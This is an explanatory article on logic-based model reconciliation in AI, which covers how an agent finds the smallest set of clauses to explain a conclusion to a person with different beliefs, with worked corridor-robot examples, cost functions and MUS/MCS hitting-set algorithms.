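# Logic-based model reconciliation: explaining an agent's conclusion to a person who knows different things

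## What does it mean to explain a conclusion to someone who knows different things?

Logic-based model reconciliation is a method in artificial intelligence for explaining a conclusion to a person who does not share the knowledge behind it. One set of logical formulas represents what an AI agent believes, and another represents what the person believes. The conclusion follows from the agent's set but not from the person's. The explanation is a small change to the person's set that makes the conclusion follow from it too. The method grew out of research on automated planning, in which a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, but its definitions apply to any conclusion that logic can express.

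In an example adapted from *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues, 2025), a service robot has to deliver a package in an office building and takes corridor B, although corridor A is shorter. Ruth, a supervisor, asks why. The robot replies that there is maintenance work in corridor A. This is true and part of the reason, but Ruth walked past the work this morning and assumes that a robot can get by. She doesn't know that the work makes the corridor impassable, so the reply doesn't explain the robot's choice to her.

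Omar, another supervisor, has heard that the work finished yesterday. The same reply is news to him, but it contradicts what he heard, and he will think the robot is mistaken for as long as he believes it. The robot's reply is correct in both conversations, but it fails with Ruth because she is missing a different fact, and with Omar because he has a false belief.

### The logical vocabulary

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false. Let w stand for "there is maintenance work in corridor A", p for "corridor A is impassable" and b for "the robot takes corridor B".

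A clause joins propositions, or their negations, with "or". A single proposition also counts as a clause. The rule "if there is work in corridor A, the corridor is impassable" becomes the clause ¬w ∨ p, which reads "no work, or impassable". The two are equivalent because each is false only when there is work and the corridor is passable.

A knowledge base, KB for short, is a set of formulas that somebody takes to be true, all at once. The robot's knowledge base is

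KB_a = { w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b }

or, in words: there is work in corridor A; work makes the corridor impassable; if corridor A is impassable, the robot takes corridor B. A knowledge base that consists only of clauses is in conjunctive normal form. Insisting on this form costs nothing in generality, as Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, point out, because any formula of propositional logic has an equivalent in that form.

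A knowledge base is consistent if at least one way of assigning "true" and "false" to the propositions makes every formula in it true. KB_a is consistent, since all its formulas are true when w, p and b are true. The set { w, ¬w } is inconsistent.

A knowledge base KB entails a formula φ, written KB ⊨ φ, if φ is true in every situation in which the whole knowledge base is true. Three propositions allow eight situations, and KB_a is true in only one of them. Since b is true in that situation, KB_a ⊨ b.

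Ruth's knowledge base, KB_h = { w, ¬p ∨ b }, does not entail b, because it is consistent with a situation in which there is work, the corridor is passable and the robot does not take corridor B. Telling her w changes nothing, because she already has it. Once she learns ¬w ∨ p, her knowledge base entails b.

Checking every situation soon becomes impractical, since n propositions allow 2ⁿ of them. Instead, we can test whether KB together with ¬φ is unsatisfiable, meaning that no situation makes all of it true. KB entails φ exactly when this holds, because a situation in which KB is true and φ is false would be a counterexample. For the robot, we add ¬b to KB_a. Then ¬p ∨ b requires the corridor to be passable, which by ¬w ∨ p means there is no work. This contradicts w, which is in the knowledge base, so b follows.

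The test is uninformative when the knowledge base contradicts itself. Suppose Omar knows both rules but believes ¬w, and somebody adds w to his knowledge base without removing ¬w. His knowledge base is now unsatisfiable, and it stays unsatisfiable whatever else is added. The test would then "prove" both that the robot takes corridor B and that it does not. This is why Vasileiou and colleagues define entailment for consistent knowledge bases, and why Omar has to give up ¬w as well as learn w.

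### What a SAT solver does

A SAT solver (short for "satisfiability") carries out this test. It takes a formula in conjunctive normal form and either returns an assignment that makes the formula true or reports that there is none. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic procedure. The solver picks a value for one proposition and works out what that choice forces. Whenever all but one of the members of a clause are false, the last one has to be true. (The argument from ¬b back to "no work" was a chain of such steps.) If these forced values lead to a contradiction, the solver backs up and tries the other value. Modern solvers also derive a new clause from each contradiction and keep it to avoid reaching the same dead end again.

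Satisfiability is very hard to decide in the worst case. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the 1970s that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every input would also give a fast method for a huge family of other difficult problems. Nobody has found such a method. In practice, solvers do far better than that result suggests. Fichte and colleagues report that clause-learning solvers ran up to a hundred times faster than any rival approach on formulas from hardware and software checking, with tens of thousands of propositions and clauses. They also warn that a solver may fail to answer within a reasonable time.

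For explanation, the important answer is "unsatisfiable", because it establishes an entailment. It is also harder to verify than "satisfiable". Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by putting the values into the formula, but users of early solvers had no way to confirm that no assignment exists. Solvers that output a proof with the answer have since made this possible.

### From planning to knowledge bases in general

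*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of reconciling two models. Earlier planning programs explained a plan using their own account of the current state, the available actions and the goal. The paper calls this "soliloquy". It says a soliloquy may suit an expert who is debugging the system and knows how it works internally, but is "completely unrealistic" for most other people, who judge the plan by their own understanding of the task.

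One example is the Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving because it may otherwise topple over. To move a block, it plans to pick up the block, tuck, drive, and put the block down. Tucking seems pointless to a person who does not know about the risk of toppling, since in that person's model the robot could get the same result in fewer steps. A full explanation in the robot's own terms could go through every action, but the person only needs to learn that driving requires a tucked arm. With that correction, the four-step plan is also the best plan in the person's model.

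Chakraborti and colleagues also considered having the robot behave as the person expects, so that nobody needs an explanation. But this limits what the robot can do, and sometimes it isn't possible. A Fetch robot, for example, would fall over if it drove with its arm out to match the person's expectations.

The 2017 work described both models in PDDL, a standard language for stating planning problems. Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2019), in *A Preliminary Logic-based Approach for Explanation Generation*, dropped that requirement. They defined the problem for any two knowledge bases, where the first entails a formula φ and the second does not. The task is to find a set of formulas from the first that makes the second entail φ when added to it. When the logic is propositional, a SAT solver can check entailment. The definition does not involve actions or goals, and the paper argues that the approach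 applies to any problem that a logical language can express.

That argument is sound as far as the definitions go, but the evidence for it in 2019 was weaker. The experiments used randomly generated knowledge bases and one toy planning domain, in which a program stacks blocks. The random knowledge bases were enough to show that the algorithm runs outside planning, but not that it gives anyone a useful answer there. The 2019 paper also left people like Omar for later work. It noted that adding formulas is sometimes not enough, and that one must also persuade the listener that something in their knowledge base is wrong.

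The general idea does not depend on logic either. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) observe in their survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, that the person's model could equally be a graph, a planning problem or a logic program. Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, use no explicit model of the person. In their system for a wheelchair-mounted robot arm, a language model compares the user's question with the robot's records. If the user asks why the arm will not grasp the "greenish cup", the system looks for a matching object, finds that the robot has not registered any green mug in the scene, and tells the user so. The logical version adds an exact criterion for when an explanation has succeeded and an exact sense in which one explanation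 is smaller than another.

### Explanations that ignore the listener and explanations that do not

Researchers often motivate model reconciliation with theory of mind, the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs to others and to recognise that those beliefs may differ from one's own. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022) make this link directly in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a review drawing on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences, provides independent support. Two of its main findings are that people shape an explanation by what they believe the other person believes, and that people hardly ever expect the complete cause of an event and settle for one or two causes out of many. Both findings fit the corridor case well. They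 support the claim that a good explanation depends on who is listening, but they don't establish whether a set of clauses describes a listener's beliefs well.

The literature has a name for an explanation that takes no account of the listener: monolithic. In the definition that Vasileiou and colleagues give, a monolithic explanation is a set of formulas from the agent's knowledge base that entails the conclusion and from which nothing can be dropped. For the robot's choice of corridor there is only one, and it consists of all three clauses, because without any one of them the conclusion no longer follows. It is the same for every listener. A model reconciling explanation depends on KB_h as well:

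| Listener | Already believes | Must be told | Must give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | w, ¬p ∨ b | ¬w ∨ p | nothing |
| Omar | ¬w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b | w | ¬w |
| A visitor who knows nothing | nothing | all three clauses | nothing |

The two notions coincide when the listener's knowledge base is empty, as in the visitor's row. So one can think of a monolithic explanation as what an agent produces if it assumes that the listener knows nothing relevant.

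Monolithic explanations are still correct, but they can be longer than necessary. If the robot recited all three clauses to Ruth, she would have what she needs, because repeating what she already believes doesn't make the explanation invalid. In 2019 experiments by Vasileiou and colleagues on a block-stacking problem with 225 formulas, the shortest explanation had 4 formulas when they counted all of them and 1 when they counted only those new to the listener. On random knowledge bases of 1,000 formulas, the figures were 117 and 97, which is a much smaller saving proportionally and still leaves a long explanation. The saving depends on how much of the relevant reasoning the listener already has.

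Even the full recital does not work for Omar, because it contradicts his belief ¬w and does not include retracting it. Taking KB_h into account shortens an explanation for a listener who only lacks information, but it can determine whether an explanation works at all for a listener with a false belief.

### What the method takes for granted

The standard formulation rests on four assumptions:

- The agent's knowledge is correct and complete. Vasileiou and colleagues mean by this that the agent treats its own model as the absolute truth about the problem, so that any error or gap must lie on the human side.
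- The agent knows KB_h. What it has in practice is an estimate. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a robot would have to learn the person's model, and assumed that it was available so that they could concentrate on generating explanations.
- Both parties share a vocabulary, so that w means the same thing to the robot and to Ruth.
- The human accepts what the agent tells them. Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues*, separate two things that this assumption runs together, namely understanding an agent's decision and agreeing with it.

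Using entailment also requires an assumption about the person's reasoning ability. A knowledge base entails all its consequences immediately, but people do not see every consequence of what they believe. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed in 2017 that the person can plan as well as the planner can. Vasileiou and colleagues make a weaker assumption in 2025, that a person with enough time and a well-formed explanation can check that the conclusion follows. The 2020 survey treats helping a person who has every fact but still cannot see the conclusion as a separate task, which it calls inference reconciliation.

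## What counts as an explanation, and which one is smallest?

The robot in the corridor example had only one line of reasoning for taking corridor B. An agent that knows more can usually reach the same conclusion in several ways, so it needs a test for whether a set of clauses explains the conclusion and a way to choose among the sets that pass. The usual choice is the set that tells the person as little as possible. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still describes these explanations as transferring "a minimum number of necessary updates" from the agent to the user.

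As before, KB_a entails φ and KB_h does not. The task is to find a set ε of clauses from KB_a such that KB_h entails φ once the person has added ε to it and removed whatever contradicts ε.

In model reconciliation, the clauses of an explanation must come from KB_a, so the agent can only tell people things that it believes itself. Abduction, an older form of explanation in logic, allows any statement that is consistent with what the person knows and makes φ follow when added to it. *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son, 2020) traces abduction to work by Hector Levesque in 1989.

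### Three definitions

A support for φ, like a monolithic explanation, is a set of clauses that entails φ but no longer does if any clause is removed. The update, ε \ KB_h, is the part of such a set ε that is missing from the person's knowledge base KB_h. Papers by largely the same group combine supports and updates in different ways.

In 2020 work on hitting sets, Vasileiou and colleagues let the support include clauses from both knowledge bases, so the person's own beliefs can supply some of the premises. They aim to make the update as small as possible.

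In their 2022 definition, Vasileiou and colleagues are stricter about where the reasons come from. They require ε to lie wholly inside KB_a and to entail φ without help from the person's beliefs. But they don't require ε to be minimal, so all of KB_a also counts as an explanation. A separate cost function then ranks the candidates.

In 2025, Vasileiou and colleagues defined an explanation as a pair ⟨ε⁺, ε⁻⟩, where ε⁺ contains clauses from KB_a to add and ε⁻ contains clauses from KB_h to retract. The condition is

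(KB_h ∪ ε⁺) \ ε⁻ ⊨ φ

and the definition puts no limit on the size of either part. In 2020 the group had already described an explanation as a pair, to distinguish it from a diagnosis, which identifies the faulty parts of a system and never requires removing knowledge. The 2019 version of the framework had no use for retractions, because, as Vasileiou and colleagues point out, it assumed that KB_h was a subset of KB_a. A person could then lack knowledge but never be wrong.

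| Definition | Source of the premises | Do the agent's clauses have to entail φ alone? | What it minimises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | KB_a and KB_h | no | the number of new clauses |
| 2022 | KB_a | yes | whatever the cost function measures |
| 2025 | additions from KB_a, plus what remains of KB_h | no | nothing |

The definitions give different results when a person has beliefs of their own that lead to φ. Suppose the robot also knows that it is Tuesday, and a receptionist holds only one relevant belief, that the robot takes corridor B on Tuesdays. Under the 2020 and 2025 definitions, "it is Tuesday" is a complete explanation, because this single clause is true and gives the receptionist a valid argument for the right conclusion. But the day of the week has nothing to do with the robot's choice. The 2022 definition excludes this answer because "it is Tuesday" entails nothing about corridors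 by itself. The robot would have to give its actual reasons, the three clauses about the maintenance work.

Vasileiou and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with two variants of their definition. One takes the whole support from KB_a, which they say some settings, such as planning, require. The other lets the person's beliefs fill gaps but requires the update to be part of some support inside KB_a. Both variants rule out the answer about Tuesday. They seem better for most purposes, because someone who asks why the robot did something usually wants the robot's reasons. The basic definition guarantees only that the person ends up with some argument for the conclusion.

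### A worked example

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the 2022 definition with

KB_a = { a, b, a→c, a∧b→c } and φ = c.

The arrow reads "if … then", so a→c is the clause ¬a ∨ c, and a∧b→c is the clause ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c. KB_a contains two supports for c:

- ε₁ = { a, a→c }
- ε₂ = { a, b, a∧b→c }

Take first a person who believes only a, and then one who believes a and ¬b. The updates are the same for both people, but the retractions are not:

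| Explanation | Update | Size of update | Retraction if KB_h = {a} | Retraction if KB_h = {a, ¬b} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε₁ | a→c | 1 | none | none |
| ε₂ | b, a∧b→c | 2 | none | ¬b |
| all of KB_a | b, a→c, a∧b→c | 3 | none | ¬b |

ε₁ has the smallest update in both cases, and it also spares the second person a correction. That person goes on believing ¬b, which the agent takes to be false. The definitions allow this on purpose. In an example that Vasileiou and colleagues give, the agent believes that block A is on block B and the person believes the reverse, and if the explanation does not touch the matter, the two still disagree about it afterwards. Reconciliation in this sense extends only as far as φ needs.

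The 2025 definition gives slightly different answers here. Since a is already in KB_h, the agent doesn't have to repeat it, and the pair ⟨{a→c}, ∅⟩ is enough. For the person who believes ¬b, the pair ⟨{a→c}, {¬b}⟩ also satisfies the definition, although retracting ¬b doesn't help derive c. Any preference for short additions or few retractions has to come from outside the definition, such as from the algorithm.

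The 2022 paper also compares ε₁ with ε₂ by generality rather than by counting. ε₁ is true in two situations, since b can be either true or false, while ε₂ is true only when b is true. ε₁ is therefore the more general support, and a person who accepts it commits to less.

### Two senses of "smallest"

Both ε₁ and ε₂ are subset-minimal, because nothing can be dropped from either. Only ε₁ is cardinality-minimal, meaning that no support has fewer clauses.

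Subset-minimal supports are much easier to find than the smallest one. An algorithm can start with KB_a and remove clauses one at a time, as long as c still follows from the rest. But if it removes a→c first, it stops at ε₂, and nothing in ε₂ shows that a shorter support exists. To guarantee the smallest support, an algorithm has to compare alternatives, which requires hitting sets.

A conclusion can have many subset-minimal supports. Researchers who work on ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for fields such as medicine, call these supports "justifications". *Axiom Pinpointing* (2020), a survey of that work, includes a small example in which one conclusion has three justifications. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) notes that, in the worst case, the number of justifications grows exponentially with the size of the ontology.

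For example, suppose a conclusion is ten steps from a known fact, and the agent knows two ways of making each step, each with two clauses of its own. Together with the starting fact, that makes 41 clauses. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 supports, one for each series of choices, and each has 21 clauses. All of them are cardinality-minimal, so the criterion does not narrow the choice.

### What to count

Vasileiou and colleagues propose three cost functions for ranking explanations:

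- C₁ counts all the clauses in ε.
- C₂ counts only the clauses in ε that are not in KB_h, which is the size of the update.
- C₃ counts the literals in ε. A literal is a proposition or its negation, so ¬w ∨ p has two.

An explanation is "most preferred" under a cost function if no other explanation has a lower cost. In the worked example, all three functions rank ε₁ first, giving it costs of 2, 1 and 3, compared with 3, 2 and 5 for ε₂.

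They can also disagree. In the earlier example, Ruth knows that there is work in corridor A (w) and that the robot takes corridor B if A is impassable (¬p ∨ b). Suppose the robot now has two more reasons for taking corridor B. A manager has ordered it to (m), and it obeys such orders (¬m ∨ b). Its sensor has also detected something in corridor A that is either a crate or a trolley (k ∨ t), and it takes corridor B in either case (¬k ∨ b and ¬t ∨ b). Ruth knows nothing about the order or the obstacle.

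| Explanation | C₁: all clauses | C₂: new to Ruth | C₃: literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order: m, ¬m ∨ b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The work: w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| The obstacle: k ∨ t, ¬k ∨ b, ¬t ∨ b | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Under C₁ and C₃, the robot should tell Ruth about the order. Under C₂, it should tell her that the work makes the corridor impassable. C₁ ranks the work and the obstacle equally, while C₃ ranks the work ahead because the obstacle requires reasoning by cases, which takes longer clauses.

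Only C₂ depends on what Ruth believes. An agent that minimises C₁ or C₃ picks the same support for every listener and can adapt it only by leaving out the parts they already know, which defeats much of the purpose of model reconciliation. One argument for C₁ is that C₂ ignores the work Ruth does to combine the new clause with two old ones before she reaches the conclusion. The cost is supposed to represent effort, but Vasileiou and colleagues leave open whether that means the agent's effort in presenting the explanation, the person's effort in understanding it, or both.

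In practice the group minimises the update, even in the 2022 experiments that set the cost to the length of ε, which appears to be C₁. Their search algorithm adds only clauses that the person lacks, so the length of its output is the number of new clauses. For the same reason, the output may not entail φ without the person's beliefs, although the group's definition requires it to.

### "Because I said so"

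Suppose the robot stores its decision, so that b is itself a clause of KB_a. Adding {b} to Ruth's knowledge base then makes it entail b. The only smaller update is the empty one, which works only if her knowledge base already entails b. But the update {b} just repeats the conclusion that the robot takes corridor B, without giving Ruth a reason for it.

Vasileiou and colleagues compare this to a parent who answers a child's "why?" with "because I said so". They consider such answers usually undesirable, but acceptable when the thing to be explained is an assumption or a bare fact that the person has missed. The distinction is sensible, but their cost functions do not reflect it. C₁, C₂ and C₃ all give {b} a cost of 1, the lowest possible for any explanation.

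In 2025, Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly excluded such answers. They do not count a set of formulas logically equivalent to φ as a monolithic explanation, because it is uninformative. However, their definition of a model reconciling explanation does not repeat the exclusion, and the pair ⟨{b}, ∅⟩ satisfies that definition. The 2020 definition has the same gap. The 2020 paper uses the word "trivial" for the opposite extreme, in which the agent gives the person all of KB_a.

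Even if the exclusion applied everywhere, it would rule out only the most obvious cases. Let s stand for "the robot has selected corridor B", and suppose KB_a contains s and ¬s ∨ b. These two clauses entail b but are not equivalent to it, since b could be true without s, so they pass the test. Ruth then learns that the robot takes corridor B because it selected corridor B. This has the same logical form as a real explanation, such as "a manager ordered it, and it obeys orders", so a purely logical test can't separate them.

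### The same knowledge in different clauses

Whether φ is a clause of KB_a depends on how KB_a is written, and so do the explanations the agent can give. The knowledge base in the worked example, { a, b, a→c, a∧b→c }, is logically equivalent to { a, b, c }, because each is true only when a, b and c are all true. The two sets entail the same formulas, but an agent with the second one can explain c only by stating c.

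Requiring an explanation to consist of clauses in KB_a can also exclude a good answer. The most natural thing to tell Ruth is probably p, "corridor A is impassable". It is true, it is a single clause, and together with ¬p ∨ b it gives her the conclusion b. But p is not in KB_a. The robot derives it from w and the rule ¬w ∨ p, so under the definitions it can only tell her the rule. Allowing the robot to use everything that follows from KB_a would fix this, but it would also allow b itself as an explanation.

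Proofs are one way to avoid this problem. In *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies*, a proof is a tree with stored statements at its leaves, the conclusion at its root, and intermediate results such as p in between. The size of a proof is the number of statements in the tree, and its depth is the longest path from a leaf to the root. Both measure how much reasoning the person has to follow, which a count of premises does not.

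The number of formulas in an explanation also depends on how the knowledge is encoded. Vasileiou and colleagues describe a person who does not know that a generator can be switched off, which people would probably think of as one missing fact. The update in their example has four kinds of formula, covering what the action requires, what it brings about, when it must have happened, and that it cannot coincide with switching on. Each kind occurs once for each of two time steps, which makes eight formulas. For a plan with ten steps, the same gap would take forty. To keep the search manageable, the group bundles the copies of a formula across time steps into a single "macro-formula", which reduces the eight to four.

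Comparing the lengths of explanations from the same knowledge base is still meaningful if whoever wrote it divided its contents evenly. Comparing lengths across knowledge bases, or treating length as a measure of difficulty, is much riskier.

### Weighting the clauses

Clauses need not count equally. We can give each clause a weight and look for the update with the lowest total weight. If every weight is 1, this is the same as C₂. Vasileiou and colleagues proposed weights in 2020 as future work and expected them to need only a small change to their algorithm.

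Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns (2023), in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, applied the idea to a related task. Their program explains the solution of a logic puzzle as a series of small deductions, and its cost function adds up weights for the constraints and earlier results that each deduction uses. They give a puzzle's own clues higher weights than the simple rules shared by every puzzle of its kind, because they consider clues harder to reason with. They note that subset-minimal sets often don't have the lowest total weight, and their algorithms guarantee a set that does. The algorithms also ran up to 56% faster on average than the standard approach, which gives no such guarantee.

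Weights deal well with the crude form of "because I said so", in which the agent gives φ as its own explanation. If φ's weight is one higher than the sum of all the others, the agent will give that answer only when nothing else works, which is when it is acceptable. Weights can also break ties. Suppose a supervisor already knows that the robot obeys orders and that maintenance work blocks corridors. Then "a manager ordered it" and "there is work in corridor A" are both complete updates of one clause. The work is probably the more useful answer for somebody responsible for safety, and a lower weight on w would select it. Vasileiou and colleagues separate explanations of equal length differently, by preferring the more probable one. In one of their examples, two explanations of two clauses each account for the conclusion equally well, and the one with probability 0.80 ranks above the one with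 probability 0.68.

But a designer has to choose the weights. One who notices that s merely restates b can give s a high weight, but the method does not detect the redundancy automatically. Because the weights are summed, they cannot represent that two easy clauses are hard to combine. They also attach to clauses, so a designer who splits one rule into two has to split its weight as well. Gamba and colleagues say only that the cost function should approximate how understandable a step is to a human, and they guarantee an optimal explanation only relative to that function. Experiments with people are needed to test whether explanations with lower total weights are easier to understand.

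## How is the smallest update computed, and what do hard and soft clauses do?

An agent could find the smallest update by brute force, testing every set of clauses that the person lacks, from smallest to largest, but 41 missing clauses form about 2.2 trillion sets. In their 2020 work on hitting sets, Vasileiou and colleagues proposed an algorithm that uses each failed candidate to rule out others. When a candidate update fails, the algorithm computes a set of clauses from which every successful update must include at least one. It adds this set to a list, then tries a smallest set of clauses that includes at least one from every set on the list.

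### Minimal contradictions and minimal repairs

This works because of a fact about contradictory sets of clauses. Two of the robot's reasons for choosing corridor B are the maintenance work (w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b) and the manager's order (m, ¬m ∨ b). If we add ¬b to these five clauses, each reason contradicts it on its own.

A minimal unsatisfiable set, or MUS, is a contradictory set of clauses that becomes consistent if we remove any one of them. The example contains two:

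- { w, ¬w ∨ p, ¬p ∨ b, ¬b }
- { m, ¬m ∨ b, ¬b }

A minimal correction set, or MCS, is a set of clauses whose removal makes a contradictory knowledge base consistent, where every removal is needed. One MCS here is {¬b}. The other six each contain one clause from the argument about the work and one from the argument about the order, such as {w, m}. Removing w alone is not enough, because the argument about the order still leads to b. Liffiton and Sakallah, in *Algorithms for Computing Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets of Constraints*, compare finding a single MUS to pointing at one hole to explain why a sieve doesn't hold water.

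A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them. It is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set, but a minimal hitting set is not always a smallest one. For the collection {1, 4} and {2, 3, 4}, both {1, 2} and {4} are minimal, but only {4} is smallest. Finding a minimal hitting set is easy, whereas finding a smallest one is NP-hard.

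The MUSes of a contradictory knowledge base are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its MCSes, and vice versa. Raymond Reiter showed this duality in 1987 in work on diagnosing faulty systems, where an MUS is called a "conflict" and an MCS a "diagnosis". Part of the reason for the duality is that repairing a knowledge base requires breaking every MUS in it, so every MCS must hit every MUS.

The algorithm needs the other half, which Liffiton and Sakallah admit is less intuitive. Take any set S of clauses from the knowledge base. If S shares no clause with some MCS, then S lies within the clauses that remain after we remove that MCS. Those clauses are consistent, so S is too. Conversely, if S is consistent, we can keep adding clauses to it until any other clause would cause a contradiction. The clauses left out form an MCS, and S contains none of them. So a set of clauses is contradictory exactly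 when it hits every MCS, meaning it shares at least one clause with each, and the minimal contradictory sets are the minimal hitting sets.

Liffiton and Sakallah look for contradictions by first finding repairs, because consistent sets of clauses are easier to find than contradictory ones. Each repair, or MCS, is the set of clauses left out of a largest-possible consistent set.

### From contradictions to supports

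A knowledge base entails φ exactly when adding ¬φ makes it contradictory. If the knowledge base is consistent on its own, every resulting MUS must contain ¬φ. The other clauses in the MUS form a support, because together they entail φ but no longer do if any of them is dropped. Removing ¬φ from a smallest MUS therefore gives a smallest support. In the corridor example, removing ¬b from the two MUSes leaves the argument about the work and the argument about the order.

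Many programs can extract an MUS, but they don't guarantee a smallest one. In *Quantified maximum satisfiability*, Ignatiev, Janota and Marques-Silva (2015) give a formula of ten clauses with exactly two MUSes, one of six clauses and one of four. They say a modern extractor would normally return the one with six, for reasons such as the order of the clauses or the way the underlying SAT solver propagates values.

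### Hard and soft clauses

In a given computation, the solver must keep every hard clause but may drop soft ones. Liffiton and Sakallah describe how to do this with an ordinary SAT solver. For each soft clause C, we introduce a new proposition y and replace C with ¬y ∨ C ("if y, then C"). We leave hard clauses unchanged. The solver must satisfy C if y is true, but can ignore C if y is false, because the new clause is then already true. It chooses the value of each y during its normal search, and so determines which soft clauses to keep.

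In their 2025 paper, Vasileiou and colleagues describe hard clauses as having infinite weight. In practice, a weight one higher than the sum of all the soft weights is enough, since no combination of soft clauses can then outweigh a hard one.

In model reconciliation, a clause is soft when the algorithm still has to decide whether the explanation needs it. The same clause can be soft in one solver call and hard in the next. The labels don't reflect certainty, as they often do in other uses, because the agent is equally sure of everything in KB_a. *Reasoning About Inconsistent Formulas* (Marques-Silva and Mencía, 2020) gives an example where they do reflect certainty. General rules about parents and newborn children are hard because they are certain, and statements about particular people are soft because they may be wrong.

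The negated conclusion ¬φ is hard in every call that includes it, so every MCS consists of clauses from the knowledge base. If ¬φ were soft, the solver could always remove the contradiction by dropping it, and the resulting MCS, {¬φ}, would not show which clauses support φ.

When some clauses are hard, Marques-Silva and Mencía define MUSes and MCSes over the soft clauses only. An MUS is then a minimal set of soft clauses that contradicts the hard ones. Vasileiou and colleagues call this a "partial MUS" because the contradiction also needs some of the hard clauses. The duality between MUSes and MCSes still holds. Making a clause hard removes every MCS that contains it and leaves the others unchanged. In the corridor example, making ¬b hard removes {¬b} and leaves the six pairs, whose smallest hitting set is the argument about the order, { m, ¬m ∨ b }.

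### The algorithm for one knowledge base

Vasileiou and colleagues begin with a version that ignores the listener and finds a smallest support in a single knowledge base. They adapted it from a 2015 method for finding smallest MUSes by Alexey Ignatiev, Alessandro Previti and others. Previti is also an author of the 2020 paper. Ignatiev distributes a program called forqes that implements the 2015 method, and Marques-Silva and Mencía considered it the state of the art in 2020. The adapted version works as follows:

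1. Start with an empty list of MCSes.
2. Find a smallest hitting set of the list. Its clauses are the candidate support. As long as the list is empty, so is the candidate.
3. Test whether the candidate and ¬φ are satisfiable together. All of these clauses are hard.
4. If they are not, the candidate entails φ. Return it and stop.
5. If they are, compute an MCS that contains no clause of the candidate, with ¬φ hard and the clauses of the knowledge base soft. Add it to the list and go back to step 2.

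In step 5, the solver starts with ¬φ and the candidate, which step 3 has just found to be consistent with each other. It then goes through the remaining clauses one at a time, keeping each one that is consistent with everything kept so far. The clauses it couldn't keep form an MCS. Marques-Silva and Mencía trace this procedure back to at least the mid-2000s and list several others that usually need fewer solver calls.

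Each half of the loop uses a different kind of program. A SAT solver handles the logic without taking the candidate's size into account. The other program finds the hitting set from lists of clause numbers alone, so it doesn't need the meaning of the clauses.

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate their method with this knowledge base, where the conclusion φ is a:

| Clause | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
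| C1 | a ∨ b | a or b |
| C2 | ¬b ∨ c | if b, then c |
| C3 | ¬c | not c |
| C4 | ¬b ∨ d | if b, then d |
| C5 | ¬d | not d |

The agent knows that a or b is true, and it can rule out b in two ways. First, b implies c, but c is false. Second, b implies d, but d is false. There are therefore two supports for a, { C1, C2, C3 } and { C1, C4, C5 }.

Here is one possible run of the algorithm for one knowledge base:

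| Round | Candidate | Candidate with ¬a | MCS added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no clauses | consistent | { C1 } |
| 2 | C1 | consistent | { C3, C5 } |
| 3 | C1, C3 | consistent | { C2, C5 } |
| 4 | C1, C5 | consistent | { C3, C4 } |
| 5 | C1, C2, C3 | contradictory | none; the algorithm returns the candidate |

In round 4, for instance, the list contains { C1 }, { C3, C5 } and { C2, C5 }. The smallest set that hits all three is { C1, C5 }. This candidate fails because b can be true while a and d are false. Starting from C1 and C5, the solver can keep C2 by making c true. But then it cannot keep C3, and C4 contradicts C5, so the new MCS is { C3, C4 }.

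The other support, { C1, C4, C5 }, also has three clauses, and choosing a different hitting set in round 5 would have led to it. The agent's knowledge alone gives no reason to prefer either.

### Adding the listener

Now suppose that the agent has to explain a to a person whose knowledge base is KB_h = { ¬c, f }. The person already knows that c is false, and also believes f, which has nothing to do with the matter. The agent should count only the clauses that are new to this person. The algorithm for two knowledge bases does this by making everything in KB_h hard:

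1. Start with an empty list of MCSes.
2. Mark the clauses of KB_a that the person already has as hard, and the agent's other clauses as soft.
3. If KB_a and KB_h contradict each other, remove a minimal set of clauses from KB_h that resolves the conflict.
4. Find a smallest hitting set of the list. Its clauses are the candidate update.
5. Test whether KB_h, the candidate and ¬φ are satisfiable together.
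6. If they are not, the update is sufficient. Find out which of the person's own beliefs complete the argument, return these together with the update, and stop.
7. If they are, compute an MCS among the soft clauses that contains no clause of the candidate. Add it to the list and go back to step 4.

Step 3 ensures that any later contradiction involves ¬φ. Without it, the algorithm could return an explanation of why the person and the agent disagree instead of a support for φ. In the example, the two knowledge bases are compatible, so the step does nothing.

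The person's clauses change roles from one solver call to another:

| Solver call | Hard | Soft | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving conflicts (step 3) | KB_a | the person's clauses that the agent lacks | to find what the person must give up |
| Testing a candidate (step 5) | KB_h, the candidate, ¬φ | none | to check whether φ follows |
| Computing an MCS (step 7) | KB_h, ¬φ | the agent's clauses that the person lacks | to find a set that every update must hit |
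| Completing the argument (step 6) | the update, ¬φ | KB_h | to find which of the person's beliefs the argument uses |

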